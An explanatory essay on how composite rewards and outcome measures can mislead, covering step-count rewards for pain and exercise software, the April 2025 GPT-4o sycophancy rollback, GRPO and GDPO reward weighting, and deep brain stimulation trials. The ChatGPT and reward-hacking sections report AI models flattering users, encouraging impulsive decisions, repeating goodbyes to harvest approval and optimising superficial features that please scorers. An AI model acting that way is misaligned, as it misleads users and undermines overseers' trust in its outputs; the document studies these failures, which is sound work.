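Step counts don't measure chronic pain or most of its effects, such as poor sleep and low mood. They also leave out useful activity that involves little walking, such as going back to a desk job.

Walking and pain can also change independently. The review *AI Applications for Chronic Condition Self-Management* describes a five-week pilot from 2018 in which ten people with chronic pain received activity suggestions from learning software. They walked 4.9 minutes more per day, with no difference in their back pain. So small and short a pilot is very little evidence, but its result would have counted as a success under a reward based on steps.

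A flare-up is the hardest case for a step reward. Suppose a patient who normally walks 4,000 steps a day suddenly has worse pain. The table shows two ways the next fortnight could go. The last column assumes that a 100% fall in steps scores 0, a 100% rise scores 0.5, and the patient gets recorded messages, so nothing is deducted for therapist time.

| | Steps per day | Change from previous week | Interference | Composite reward |
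|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps walking, week 1 | 4,400 | +10% | 8 | 0.375 |
| Keeps walking, week 2 | 3,300 | −25% | 7 | 0.338 |
| Rests, week 1 | 3,000 | −25% | 6 | 0.388 |
| Rests, week 2 | 4,000 | +33% | 4 | 0.633 |

In the first week, a reward based only on steps strongly favours walking through the pain. The benefit of resting shows up in the second week, but the software credits it to the second week's call. The composite narrowly favours resting in the first week, but this depends on how the designers scale the steps, which Gajane and colleagues don't specify. If a 50% fall scored 0 and a 50% rise scored 0.5, the composite would be 0.400 for walking and 0.325 for resting.

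The software can only favour the type of call that tends to precede a good score; it can't tell patients to walk or rest. If therapists used the long calls to help patients pace themselves, while the recorded messages mostly repeated the walking goal, rewarding step counts would lead the software to send more of those messages to patients with flare-ups. The possible harm is limited because all three options teach the same skills.

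The therapy probably pushed patients harder than the reward did. In both groups, each week's goal was 10% above the previous week's average, so a patient who met it exactly for eight weeks would more than double their steps. This may be what someone who has stopped moving out of fear needs, and for them, walking on a painful day can be a sign of progress. But a pedometer would give the same reading for a patient who was making an injury worse.

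The protocol also let a panel of experts overrule the software. Its example was a rule giving two hour-long calls to any patient whose activity fell by more than 20% for two weeks in a row. This rule would help a patient who had stopped moving, but not one who kept walking in severe pain.

Including self-report in the reward makes more sense here than it might with brain stimulation. Pain therapy tries to change how people think about their pain, so it has achieved much of its purpose if a patient reports that pain spoils less of their day. But self-report alone would be a poor reward too. *Nonparametric Additive Value Functions* (2023), a study of recovery from surgery, reverses the VA protocol's arrangement by having the policy recommend how much patients should move and using the negative of their daily pain score as the reward. A patient who avoided pain by lying still would score very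 well, at least until the lack of movement itself caused pain.

### An exercise assistant rewarded for steps alone

A much larger trial kept steps as the only reward. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, randomised 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups. One group got no messages. The other three got a daily message encouraging them to be active, chosen at random in one group, by fixed rules based on an initial survey in another, and by learning software in the third.

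The software chose among six message themes and two times of day. Its reward was the number of steps in the 24 hours after the message, compared with the person's usual level before the study. Users could give each message a thumbs up or down, but these ratings were part of the state, not the reward. The software could therefore keep sending messages that someone disliked as long as they walked more afterwards.

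Lee and colleagues analysed 7,711 people, 86% of them women, who had enough step data in every month.

| Average daily steps | Before the study | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 5,660 | 6,050 | 5,949 |
| Random messages | 5,594 | 6,061 | 5,948 |
| Fixed rules | 5,615 | 6,055 | 5,969 |
| Learning software | 5,606 | 6,282 | 6,096 |

In the first month, daily steps rose by 296 more in the learning group than in the group without messages, after adjustment for starting step counts. The difference is roughly three minutes of walking. The group without messages gained 390 steps a day, so more than half of the learning group's increase would probably have happened without the messages.

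By the second month, the advantage over no messages had shrunk to 210 steps. The learning group was 147 steps ahead of the random group and 135 ahead of the fixed-rule group, and neither difference was statistically significant. These were two of the trial's main comparisons, so the evidence that learning beats random messages comes only from the first month. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward contributed to the decline because it covered only the day after each message, so the software was not rewarded for keeping people interested.

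The results show that software rewarded for steps can raise recorded steps a little, at least for a month. They are much weaker evidence about health, because the trial's main outcome was the same quantity the software was optimising, and the trial included no separate measure of fitness, blood pressure, pain or injury that could have revealed harm. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which people who walk more have less disease, but healthier people also find it easier to walk, so those studies can't establish what an extra 300 steps would do for a given person.

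Some of the extra recorded steps may not have been extra walking. A tracker counts steps only when worn, so a message reminding people to put it on would raise the reward even if they walked no more. The researchers had no direct measure of how long people wore their trackers. They required only seven days a month with at least 500 steps, which someone could meet while leaving the tracker off for most of the day.

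## ChatGPT in April 2025: a user-feedback signal added to the reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the language model then used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a component to the model's training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

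### What OpenAI changed

The fullest account of this change is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), where sycophancy means excessive agreement with users. During training, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and those that score higher on a set of reward signals become more likely. The signals measure whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. OpenAI says the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour, but it has not published the weights.

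The April update combined the new reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with changes to memory, fresher data and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say what the primary signal measured. It thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that memory increases it broadly.

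This explanation is plausible, but it comes from OpenAI itself. The company could test it by retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time, but reports no such experiment. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so the data may not have been new even if this reward was.

The thumbs reward can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy either. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star, describes emails OpenAI's leaders received in March from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. According to The Decoder, the March version that OpenAI rolled back to also had sycophancy problems.

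### Good test results and uneasy testers

OpenAI's standard tests of the model gave good results before the launch. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with everyone else's. But the reactions in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so the A/B test partly measured what the model had been trained to increase. The exercise assistant's trial had the same weakness.

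Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly discourages it. The company decided to go ahead with the launch because users seemed to like the model, and now calls that the wrong decision.

The Decoder reports that the chosen version, known internally as "HH", won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* attributes a similar account to the New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. These reports are difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

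By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

The company promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new versions early. It also said that bad behaviour could now block a launch even when the A/B results were good. This last promise is the most important, because it means no amount of user approval can make up for failing the sycophancy test.

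OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs data as a reward. In its first statement, the company said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Whether this helps depends on how it measures satisfaction. If it counted return visits, HH would have scored well. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and other subjects (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026), so more details may emerge.

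### How a new signal changes an old exchange rate

Adding a new signal can weaken an old one even if the old one's coefficient stays the same. Suppose a user asks about a plan to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. In this invented example, the primary signal, whose coefficient is always 1, gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering one 5, while user approval gives the candid reply 4 and the flattering one 9.

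| Coefficient on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **8.0** | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | **9.6** | 8.6 |
| 0.8 | 11.2 | **12.2** |

At first, no amount of approval can make up for a lost point on the primary signal. With a coefficient of 0.4 on approval, 2.5 points of approval make up for it, and with 0.8, 1.25 points are enough. The flattering reply gets the higher reward once the coefficient exceeds 0.6.

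Changes that pass their tests separately can also fail when combined. Suppose two teams each add a signal that favours agreement, with the same scores as approval and a coefficient of 0.4. Each team tests its own change and finds that the candid reply still scores higher. With both changes in the model, the flattering reply scores higher. OpenAI has not said that this happened, but it would fit the company's description.

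Training also favours whichever component is easiest to raise. Suppose a small adjustment towards flattery adds 4 points of approval and lowers the primary signal by half a point, while an equally small adjustment towards better fact-checking raises the primary signal by half a point and doesn't affect approval. With a coefficient of 0.5 on approval, flattery raises the total by 1.5 points and fact-checking by 0.5, so training that follows the steepest increase would move the model three times as far towards flattery. The two would raise the total equally only if the coefficient were 0.25. A designer who chose the coefficient according to how much approval matters would miss this effect, because it depends on how easy approval is to raise.

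### A similar experiment with published weights

OpenAI hasn't published its figures, but researchers at Meta have published theirs for a comparable experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot with rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. Two versions also had a reward for replies that users were likely to mark with a heart, as predicted by a separate model trained on a million examples. The team then tested each version with real users, on at least a million prompts.

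| Weight on hearts | Helpfulness as a share of all weights | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 64% | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 54% | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The versions trained on hearts learned to say goodbye because people often send a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. These versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish.

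Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. It's hard to believe anyone would knowingly give up 16% of the helpfulness score for that. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that hearts increased by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but their own results contradict this. They do consider the version with a weight of 0.1 the better balance, though the other version would have won an A/B test that counted only hearts.

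The team applied the three rewards to separate sets of prompts instead of adding them up for each reply, so this case doesn't exactly match the invented example. The rewards still competed because all three changed the same model.

### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a result about objectives that include only some of what people care about. In one example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. The example represents limited attention and screen space by requiring the squares of the four quantities to sum to at most 100.

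The table follows one possible path, with invented starting values. It assumes that none of the four can fall below zero.

| | Revenue + engagement (rewarded) | Diversity + well-being (omitted) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.0 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| Partway | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement. After the midpoint, the reward keeps rising while the total value falls. Someone who tested the system early would conclude that the reward worked.

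The general theorem assumes that the reward stays fixed and that the system optimises it as far as possible. It also assumes that resources are limited, so the system can't keep raising one quantity without lowering another. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted quantity must be able to fall low enough. Under these assumptions, the total value eventually drops below any given level. In the table, the floor at zero limits the damage.

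Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The system could leave the omitted quantities unchanged, which is difficult when nobody has listed them. Or people could keep updating the reward to include whatever matters most at the time. This works only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for people to react.

The assumption of a fixed reward doesn't hold here, because OpenAI can stop training, revise the reward and restore an old model. According to the company, the old reward controlled sycophancy, at least indirectly. The problem in April therefore probably came more from bad weights in the reward than from a missing component, although a separate term for sycophancy might have prevented it.

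### Right components, wrong weights

In 2022, researchers trained software agents of varying capability on deliberately flawed rewards, some with the right components but the wrong weights. The more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. Sometimes behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability, so tests on weaker agents would have given little warning.

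*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in language models. Early in training, a high reward goes with real quality, but later it comes to depend on superficial features. The model usually fails by learning to produce answers that look good to the person or system scoring them, which makes the failure harder to catch by adding more scoring.

Even a small weight on a signal can be too much if the signal rewards an intermediate step toward the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the best policy for the flawed reward stays at the intermediate step forever. For example, if reaching the goal gives 100 points and takes 1,000 steps each time, a policy that keeps reaching it averages 0.1 points per step. Staying at a halfway point that gives 1 point per step yields ten times as much. User approval is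 a useful sign that an answer helped, but a chatbot can get it in every conversation without helping anyone.

### Normalising each reward before adding

Developers who train a language model on several rewards now often put the rewards on a common scale first. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, has the model write several answers to the same prompt. It adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

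*Decomposer* (2026) points out that GRPO scales the total reward but not its components, so the component that varies most tends to dominate. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) found this problem of effective weight when training a speech model. When the individual scores weren't scaled, a speech-quality score that varied a lot improved faster than a voice-similarity score that varied less.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the total can also weaken an old signal when a new one is added. Suppose the primary signal has a standard deviation of 1, and designers add an uncorrelated signal with a standard deviation of 3. The total's standard deviation rises from 1 to √10, or about 3.2, so a one-point lead on the primary signal adds 0.32 to an answer's advantage instead of 1. OpenAI doesn't say whether it trains this way.

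*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, proposes scaling each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. Here are four invented answers to one prompt, with equal weights on accuracy and approval.

| Answer | Accuracy (0 or 1) | Approval (0 to 10) | Advantage with GRPO | Advantage with GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1.20 | −0.30 |
| B | 1 | 4 | −0.24 | **+0.48** |
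| C | 0 | 6 | +0.24 | −0.48 |
| D | 0 | 8 | **+1.20** | +0.30 |

GRPO discourages both accurate answers. GDPO most strongly encourages B, which is accurate and more popular than A. (It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, which doesn't change the order.)

However, scaling does not settle how much accuracy should count relative to approval. In this group, being accurate counts as much as about 4.5 points of approval. If the four approval scores were a tenth as far apart, it would count as much as about 0.45 points. The weight of accuracy relative to approval therefore changes from prompt to prompt, depending on how much the answers' scores differ, which is the same drawback z-scores had in the clinic.

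Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on small models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to use software tools averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. In mathematics, they rewarded models for answering correctly and for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Across three models and five sets of problems, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one, so the abstract's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms" GRPO is a bit too strong.

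On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, all three models were less accurate after training with either method than before it. The 7-billion-parameter model, for example, fell from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and 53.1% with GDPO, while the share of its answers over the length limit fell from 85.6% to about 2% or less. Shortening answers was easier than solving harder problems, so training reduced length at the expense of accuracy.

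Liu and colleagues then reduced the weight on length from 1. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 made little difference, and the AIME answers got clearly longer only at 0.25. They conclude that a model often optimizes a much easier reward "regardless of the assigned weights". This makes some sense, because if a model can shorten an answer without making it wrong, any positive weight on length rewards the shorter answer.

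The team got better results by giving the point for length only if the answer was also correct, so a short wrong answer earned nothing. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose to 57.7%, above the model's starting accuracy, while 12.3% of answers exceeded the limit. Adjusting the weight on length also had a more predictable effect. Han and colleagues suggest a similar fix for the goodbyes, in which the model is optimised for hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

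Other methods from 2026 change the reward weights during training. *SAW* (2026) gives less weight to rewards that the model has nearly finished learning, because their remaining variation is mostly noise, and reports improvements over GRPO and GDPO. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) also shifts weight away from rewards the model has mastered. This may make training more efficient, but a reward can still be important after the model has mastered it, since a model that has learned to be honest, for example, would still need an incentive to stay honest.

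*ORPG* (2026) calculates a separate model update for each reward. If two updates conflict, designers can declare one reward primary, and the method removes the part of the other update that works against the primary reward. This would be a fairly direct defence against the kind of weakening OpenAI described, provided that the primary reward detects sycophancy. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues against combining rewards in a weighted sum, partly because usually no single policy maximises all of them.

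### What carries over to a treatment score

Adding a signal to a clinical score also makes the existing signals count for less. If the Duke team added a dyskinesia measure with 20% of the weight and shrank the other three in proportion, the weight of the patient's rating would fall from 50% to 40%. This drop is easy to see when the weights are percentages, but someone who adds a term with its own coefficient may not notice it.

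Before the launch, OpenAI's testers noticed something that the measurements missed, much as relatives noticed hypomania in patients whose movement had improved. OpenAI now says it will let bad behaviour block a launch. A clinic could similarly let a relative or clinician block a treatment policy, instead of adding their opinion to the score.

A language model can write anything, and training adjusts it to increase its reward over a huge number of replies, whereas the Duke team only used its composite score to choose among finished policies. The theorem about complete optimisation therefore has little bearing on that choice.

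The raters also differ. Chatbot users often can't tell whether an answer is right, and the few who press a button may not be typical. The Duke patients rated whole sessions and knew how each one had felt. Satisfying them is also part of the purpose of the treatment, so their ratings deserve more trust than a thumbs-up for a wrong answer, except when the stimulation itself has changed their mood.

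Normalising within a group would be difficult in a clinic. GRPO and GDPO compare several answers to the same prompt, but a patient can't repeat the same ten minutes. The nearest equivalent is a few sessions on one day, at different times since the last pill. A standard deviation from so few sessions is mostly noise, so the exchange rates between the three measures would vary erratically from visit to visit.

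Conditional rewards would be easier to adopt. A team could count energy savings only in sessions that the patient rates at least 6 and in which tremor is present less than 20% of the time. Saving battery power then couldn't make up for a session that missed either threshold. Someone would still have to choose the thresholds, but a patient and a neurologist can discuss them directly.

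## Stimulation trials that keep outcomes apart or let the patient choose

ADAPT-PD, the trial on which the FDA based its approval of Medtronic's adaptive stimulator, measured most of what a composite score might contain but did not combine these measurements. The investigators chose one outcome to decide whether the treatment had worked and reported the rest separately. Some smaller trials used the patient's choice between two treatments as the deciding outcome.

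### ADAPT-PD

The trial enrolled 68 people in the US, Canada and Europe who were already stable on continuous stimulation. They spent about a month on their usual settings, and clinicians then took up to two months to set up adaptive stimulation. Patients who found both the single-threshold and dual-threshold modes acceptable used each at home for 30 days, in random order and without knowing which was which. Single-threshold mode moves between its lowest and highest amplitude in a quarter of a second, while dual-threshold mode takes minutes (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024, *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*). Forty patients tried dual-threshold mode and 35 tried single-threshold mode; 30 of these patients tried both.

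The main outcome came from a diary. Every half hour, for at least three days, patients recorded whether they were asleep, "off" (the symptoms had returned) or "on" (the symptoms were under control), and whether they had troublesome dyskinesia. The investigators counted the hours of "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia, or good "on" time. They also collected watch data, clinicians' ratings of movement, questionnaires on voice, sleep and quality of life, the energy delivered and the patients' preferences. They kept these outcomes separate, so they did not have to decide how many hours of good "on" time were equivalent to a clearer voice.

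A patient counted as a success if adaptive stimulation reduced their good "on" time by no more than a set limit, and the trial required at least half the patients in each mode to succeed. The investigators first set the limit at one standard deviation. They later tightened it to two hours a day because, as the FDA explains, the original limit made it too easy for the trial to succeed by chance. This change after the fact also meant the result no longer counted as a formal test. With the two-hour limit, 91% of patients succeeded in dual-threshold mode and 79% in single-threshold mode, according to *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025).

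Even the tighter version was easy to pass. Patients' changes in good "on" time had a standard deviation of about 3 hours in dual-threshold mode. If these changes follow a bell curve, a treatment that reduced good "on" time by an average of an hour a day would still succeed in 63% of patients, well above the required half.

The separate results are more informative. The table draws on Koeglsperger and colleagues and on Medtronic's overview of the trial, *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*. All changes are relative to continuous stimulation.

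| | Dual threshold | Single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in good "on" time | +1.3 hours a day | +0.6 hours a day |
| Patients with more good "on" time | 22 | 13 |
| Patients with less good "on" time | 13 | 16 |
| Average change in stimulation energy | −13% | −15% |
| Median change in battery life | +5% a year | −4% a year |

In single-threshold mode, average good "on" time rose even though more patients lost it than gained it. This mode also delivered less energy to the brain but drained the battery sooner, presumably because sensing and constant adjustment use power too. The Duke training reward deducts points for amplitude, so it would have counted the lower stimulation energy as a saving despite the shorter battery life.

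The gain of 1.3 hours in dual-threshold mode is the most promising result. In an earlier analysis, *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement*, Bronte-Stewart estimated the gain at 1.4 hours, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.5. For comparison, Koeglsperger and colleagues estimate that starting deep brain stimulation often adds 3 to 5 hours.

But the comparison with continuous stimulation was open-label, so patients knew which one they were getting, and it wasn't randomised, since everyone had continuous stimulation first. Some of the gain could therefore come from expectation. Medtronic acknowledges that the trial can't establish that adaptive stimulation is better.

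### What the patients chose

After the home trials, patients could choose any mode, including continuous stimulation, for the next ten months. Levinson reports in *Patients pick Medtronic adaptive DBS over traditional technology* that 44 of 45 patients stayed with adaptive stimulation, 27 in dual-threshold mode and 17 in single-threshold mode.

This is less impressive than it looks because clinicians had already dropped any mode that a patient found unacceptable during the adjustment period. Of the 52 patients whose clinicians tried to set up adaptive stimulation, seven never reached the home trials, so a fairer figure is 44 of 52, or 85%. Staying on adaptive stimulation is also weaker evidence than a stated preference for it. Medtronic's overview describes the 44 as having "preferred" adaptive stimulation, but when the investigators asked directly, "more than two-thirds" reported a strong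 or moderate preference, according to a passage quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *Personalized, Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Effective in Patients With PD*.

Koeglsperger and colleagues report that about 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation although their good "on" time, the main outcome, was worse than with continuous stimulation. Patients were nearly as likely to pick an adaptive mode that had given them less good "on" time as one that had given them more. Asked about the benefits, 66% mentioned smaller swings in their symptoms, 63% better movement and 45% fewer side effects. Their quality-of-life scores didn't change.

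Perhaps these patients cared about something the diary misses. For example, two patients can each have 13 good hours a day when only one of them can plan around the bad hours. The diary may also be wrong about individuals, since it covers only a few days of a month and an unusually bad weekend could make the better treatment look worse. Some patients may simply have liked having the new system. ADAPT-PD can't separate these explanations, and a designer would need to know which is right before using preference to set the weights in a score.

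In a smaller study, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) switched eight patients to dual-threshold stimulation. The patients rated their well-being and movement separately in short questionnaires at home, for about two weeks in each condition. Overall well-being improved significantly (p = 0.007), but the improvement in general movement fell short of significance (p = 0.058). Ratings of tremor and dyskinesia barely changed.

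The ratings of well-being and movement rose by almost the same amount, 0.8 and 0.7 points, and with so few patients either p-value could easily have fallen on the other side of 0.05. The results therefore don't show that patients felt better without moving better. Both ratings came from the patients, who knew which treatment they were on, and the study had no objective measure of movement to compare them with.

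Six of the eight patients stayed on adaptive stimulation. One switched back before the programming was finished because their remaining symptoms were minor and the extra clinic visits were too much trouble. No plausible treatment score would have included those visits. The other completed the study with better ratings for both well-being and movement, but switched back because adaptive stimulation hadn't fixed their walking. A score built from those two ratings would have kept this patient on adaptive stimulation.

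### Preference as the main outcome

Because patients' reasons vary so much, a group in Cologne decided to use the patient's choice as the trial's outcome. *Comparative evaluation of standardized imaging-guided contact selection for subthalamic deep brain stimulation* (Brandt, Piotrowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of two ways to decide which electrode contacts should deliver the pulses, one using brain scans and the other using test stimulation in the clinic. Thirty patients will use each setting for a week, in random order, and neither they nor the clinicians assessing them will know which is which. At the end, each patient will choose week 1 or week 2, or decline to choose.

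The usual main outcome would be the standard motor examination, in which a clinician gives 33 scores from 0 to 4 and adds them up to a maximum of 132. Each score has equal weight, so symptoms with more scores count for more. Tremor has ten of the 33 scores and speech has one. If stimulation slightly slurs a patient's speech, the total may change by only one point, even if people can no longer understand the patient on the phone. Brandt and colleagues give this as a reason to ask for the patient's preference instead.

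They prefer a single choice to a longer preference questionnaire because it matches the decision patients and doctors face and lets patients combine the outcomes according to their own values. A single choice also avoids the problem of uneven steps on a rating scale, and they argue that it uses a small sample efficiently. The motor examination, accelerometer and questionnaires remain as secondary outcomes, so they can check a surprising preference against them.

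However, a single choice contains little information, because someone who barely prefers week 2 counts the same as someone who found week 1 unbearable. The trial is designed to detect a split of about 70 to 30, and Brandt and colleagues calculate that detecting smaller differences would require 63 patients. A preference formed after a week also can't reflect effects that take longer to appear, and patients may choose a setting because it lifted their mood.

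### When patients and physicians disagree about the result

Some effects of stimulation can take weeks to appear. In a trial for freezing of gait, in which patients feel as if their feet are stuck to the floor, Weiss, Cebi and colleagues (2026, *Disease Duration Differentiates Freezing of Gait Response to Subthalamic and Nigral Stimulation*) compared ordinary subthalamic stimulation with a combination that also stimulated the substantia nigra, just below the subthalamic nucleus. About a third of the patients in each group improved meaningfully on a walking test, but most of that improvement came between day 21 and day 90, so a one-week comparison would have missed it.

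The test showed no significant difference between the groups after 90 days. Patients and physicians, who did not know which treatment the patient was getting, also rated the overall change from 1 (much worse) through 4 (no change) to 7 (much better).

| | Subthalamic only | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' average rating | 3.70 | 3.68 |
| Physicians' average rating | 4.05 | 4.45 |
| Patients who wished to keep the settings | 8 of 23 | 11 of 22 |

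On average, the patients thought they had got slightly worse, while the physicians thought the patients had stayed the same or slightly improved. The physicians also saw an advantage for the combined treatment that the patients' ratings don't show. Averaging the two sets of ratings would give 3.9 and 4.1, which would make it look as if patients and physicians agreed that nothing had changed.

The gaps are small compared with the spread within each group, and Weiss and colleagues did not test them, so they may partly be due to chance. There is also weak evidence that the physicians' impressions were influenced by their guesses about who received which treatment. At the end, they guessed correctly for 15 of the 22 patients on the combined treatment, while only 10 of those patients guessed correctly themselves. Some disagreement is to be expected anyway, because freezing comes and goes, and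 a physician sees a patient walk for a few minutes while the patient lives with it for three months.

The last row also doesn't match the patients' own ratings, because more patients wished to keep the combined treatment even though the two groups rated their change almost identically. With 45 patients, this could easily be chance. It could also be that someone with a progressive disease can feel worse than three months ago and still want to keep a treatment they think is helping.

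### A score designed to explain preference

A better composite might predict what patients choose even if single scales don't. Marceglia, Isaias and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond UPDRS*, tried to build one using data from 11 patients who had spent two weeks on adaptive stimulation and two weeks on continuous stimulation. Nine of them preferred adaptive stimulation, without knowing which was which. If patients had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time. This is modest evidence for adaptive stimulation, but the comparison was blinded, unlike ADAPT-PD.

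The score combines the motor examination with good "on" time from the diary. To put them on a common scale, the team divided each difference between the treatments by its minimal clinically important difference, roughly the smallest change that matters to patients. They took this to be 4.83 points on the examination and 2 hours a day in the diary:

score = (points gained on the examination ÷ 4.83) + (hours of good "on" time gained ÷ 2)

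For example, if a patient does 6 points better on the motor test with adaptive stimulation but has one hour less of good "on" time, the combined score is 1.24 − 0.50 = 0.74, which favours adaptive stimulation.

| Measure | Clearly favoured adaptive stimulation, among the nine who preferred it |
|---|---|
| Motor examination alone | 6 |
| Diary alone | 3 |
| Combined score | 7 |

Marceglia and colleagues conclude that the combined score is more accurate than the scales alone. But it was right for one more patient than the motor examination, which is very weak evidence. Predicting "adaptive" for everyone, regardless of the measurements, would have been right for nine of the 11 patients, while the combined score could have been right for eight at most.

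The formula is the same for every patient, although the abstract describes the score as personalised. It treats an hour of good "on" time as equal to about 2.4 examination points. Dividing by the smallest important difference is more sensible than dividing by a standard deviation, because it at least refers to something patients notice. But two changes that are each just large enough to matter may not matter equally. Someone who hates unpredictable afternoons might give up far more than 2.4 points for a reliable extra hour. With more patients, the team could have estimated the ratio from the patients' preferences instead of assuming it.

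### Three ways to choose without a weighted sum

A clinic that doesn't trust any formula still has to pick a policy. Suppose Ruth, the invented patient who likes to sew, has four new policies to choose from. She has tried each for three days, with one measured session a day. Within each policy, her grasp speed was the same in all three sessions.

| Policy | Tremor | Comfort | Grasps per second | Her daughter's report |
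|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10%, 16%, 28% | 9, 8, 7 | 2.0 | Nothing unusual |
| Steady | 6%, 10%, 14% | 7, 8, 6 | 2.3 | Nothing unusual |
| Plain | 10%, 14%, 18% | 6, 6, 6 | 2.2 | Nothing unusual |
| Lively | 3%, 5%, 7% | 9, 9, 9 | 2.8 | Reckless spending |

The lively policy has the best average on all three measures, so any weighted sum of them would choose it, whatever the weights.

**Limits.** The team can set minimum standards that a policy has to meet regardless of its other results. Suppose Ruth and her neurologist agree to reject any policy under which her family reports dangerous behaviour or her average tremor is 20% or higher. The lively policy fails, and the other three pass.

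ADAPT-PD also relied on limits. Stanslaski and colleagues explain that in earlier studies the stimulator could reduce its amplitude to zero, and at least one of those studies found that patients' symptoms sometimes came back. Clinicians in ADAPT-PD therefore set each patient's minimum amplitude at a level that still gave acceptable relief. The software could lower the amplitude to save energy, but only down to that minimum.

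With only three sessions, one bad day can decide whether a policy near a limit passes. The calm policy passes with average tremor of 18%, but its third session would have ruled it out if the rule had been "no session above 25%". Limits also can't rank the policies that pass, because a policy gets no credit for doing better than the limit requires.

**Unbeaten options.** The next method removes a policy if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining policies are called the Pareto set. The steady policy has less average tremor than the plain one (10% against 14%), more comfort (7 against 6) and faster grasping, so the method removes the plain policy. The calm and steady policies both stay because calm is more comfortable and steady is better for movement.

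This step needs no weights, but its result depends on which measures are included. If the team had applied it to the three measured columns without the daughter's report, only the lively policy would have remained. Adding measures makes each policy more likely to be best at something, so with as many outcomes as ADAPT-PD recorded, the step might remove almost no policies. It also treats small differences as real, and three sessions are little evidence for discarding the plain policy.

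In 2012, Stuart Pocock and colleagues proposed the win ratio, which ranks outcomes by importance, for trials in heart disease, where a death matters more than a hospital stay. They compare each patient in one group with each patient in the other, first on deaths and then, if that doesn't settle it, on hospital stays. The win ratio is the number of comparisons the new treatment wins divided by the number it loses.

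Ruth's team can do the same with sessions. Ruth ranks tremor first, comfort second and grasp speed third, and says a tremor difference of less than 5 percentage points doesn't matter to her. Each cell shows which policy did better and on which outcome.

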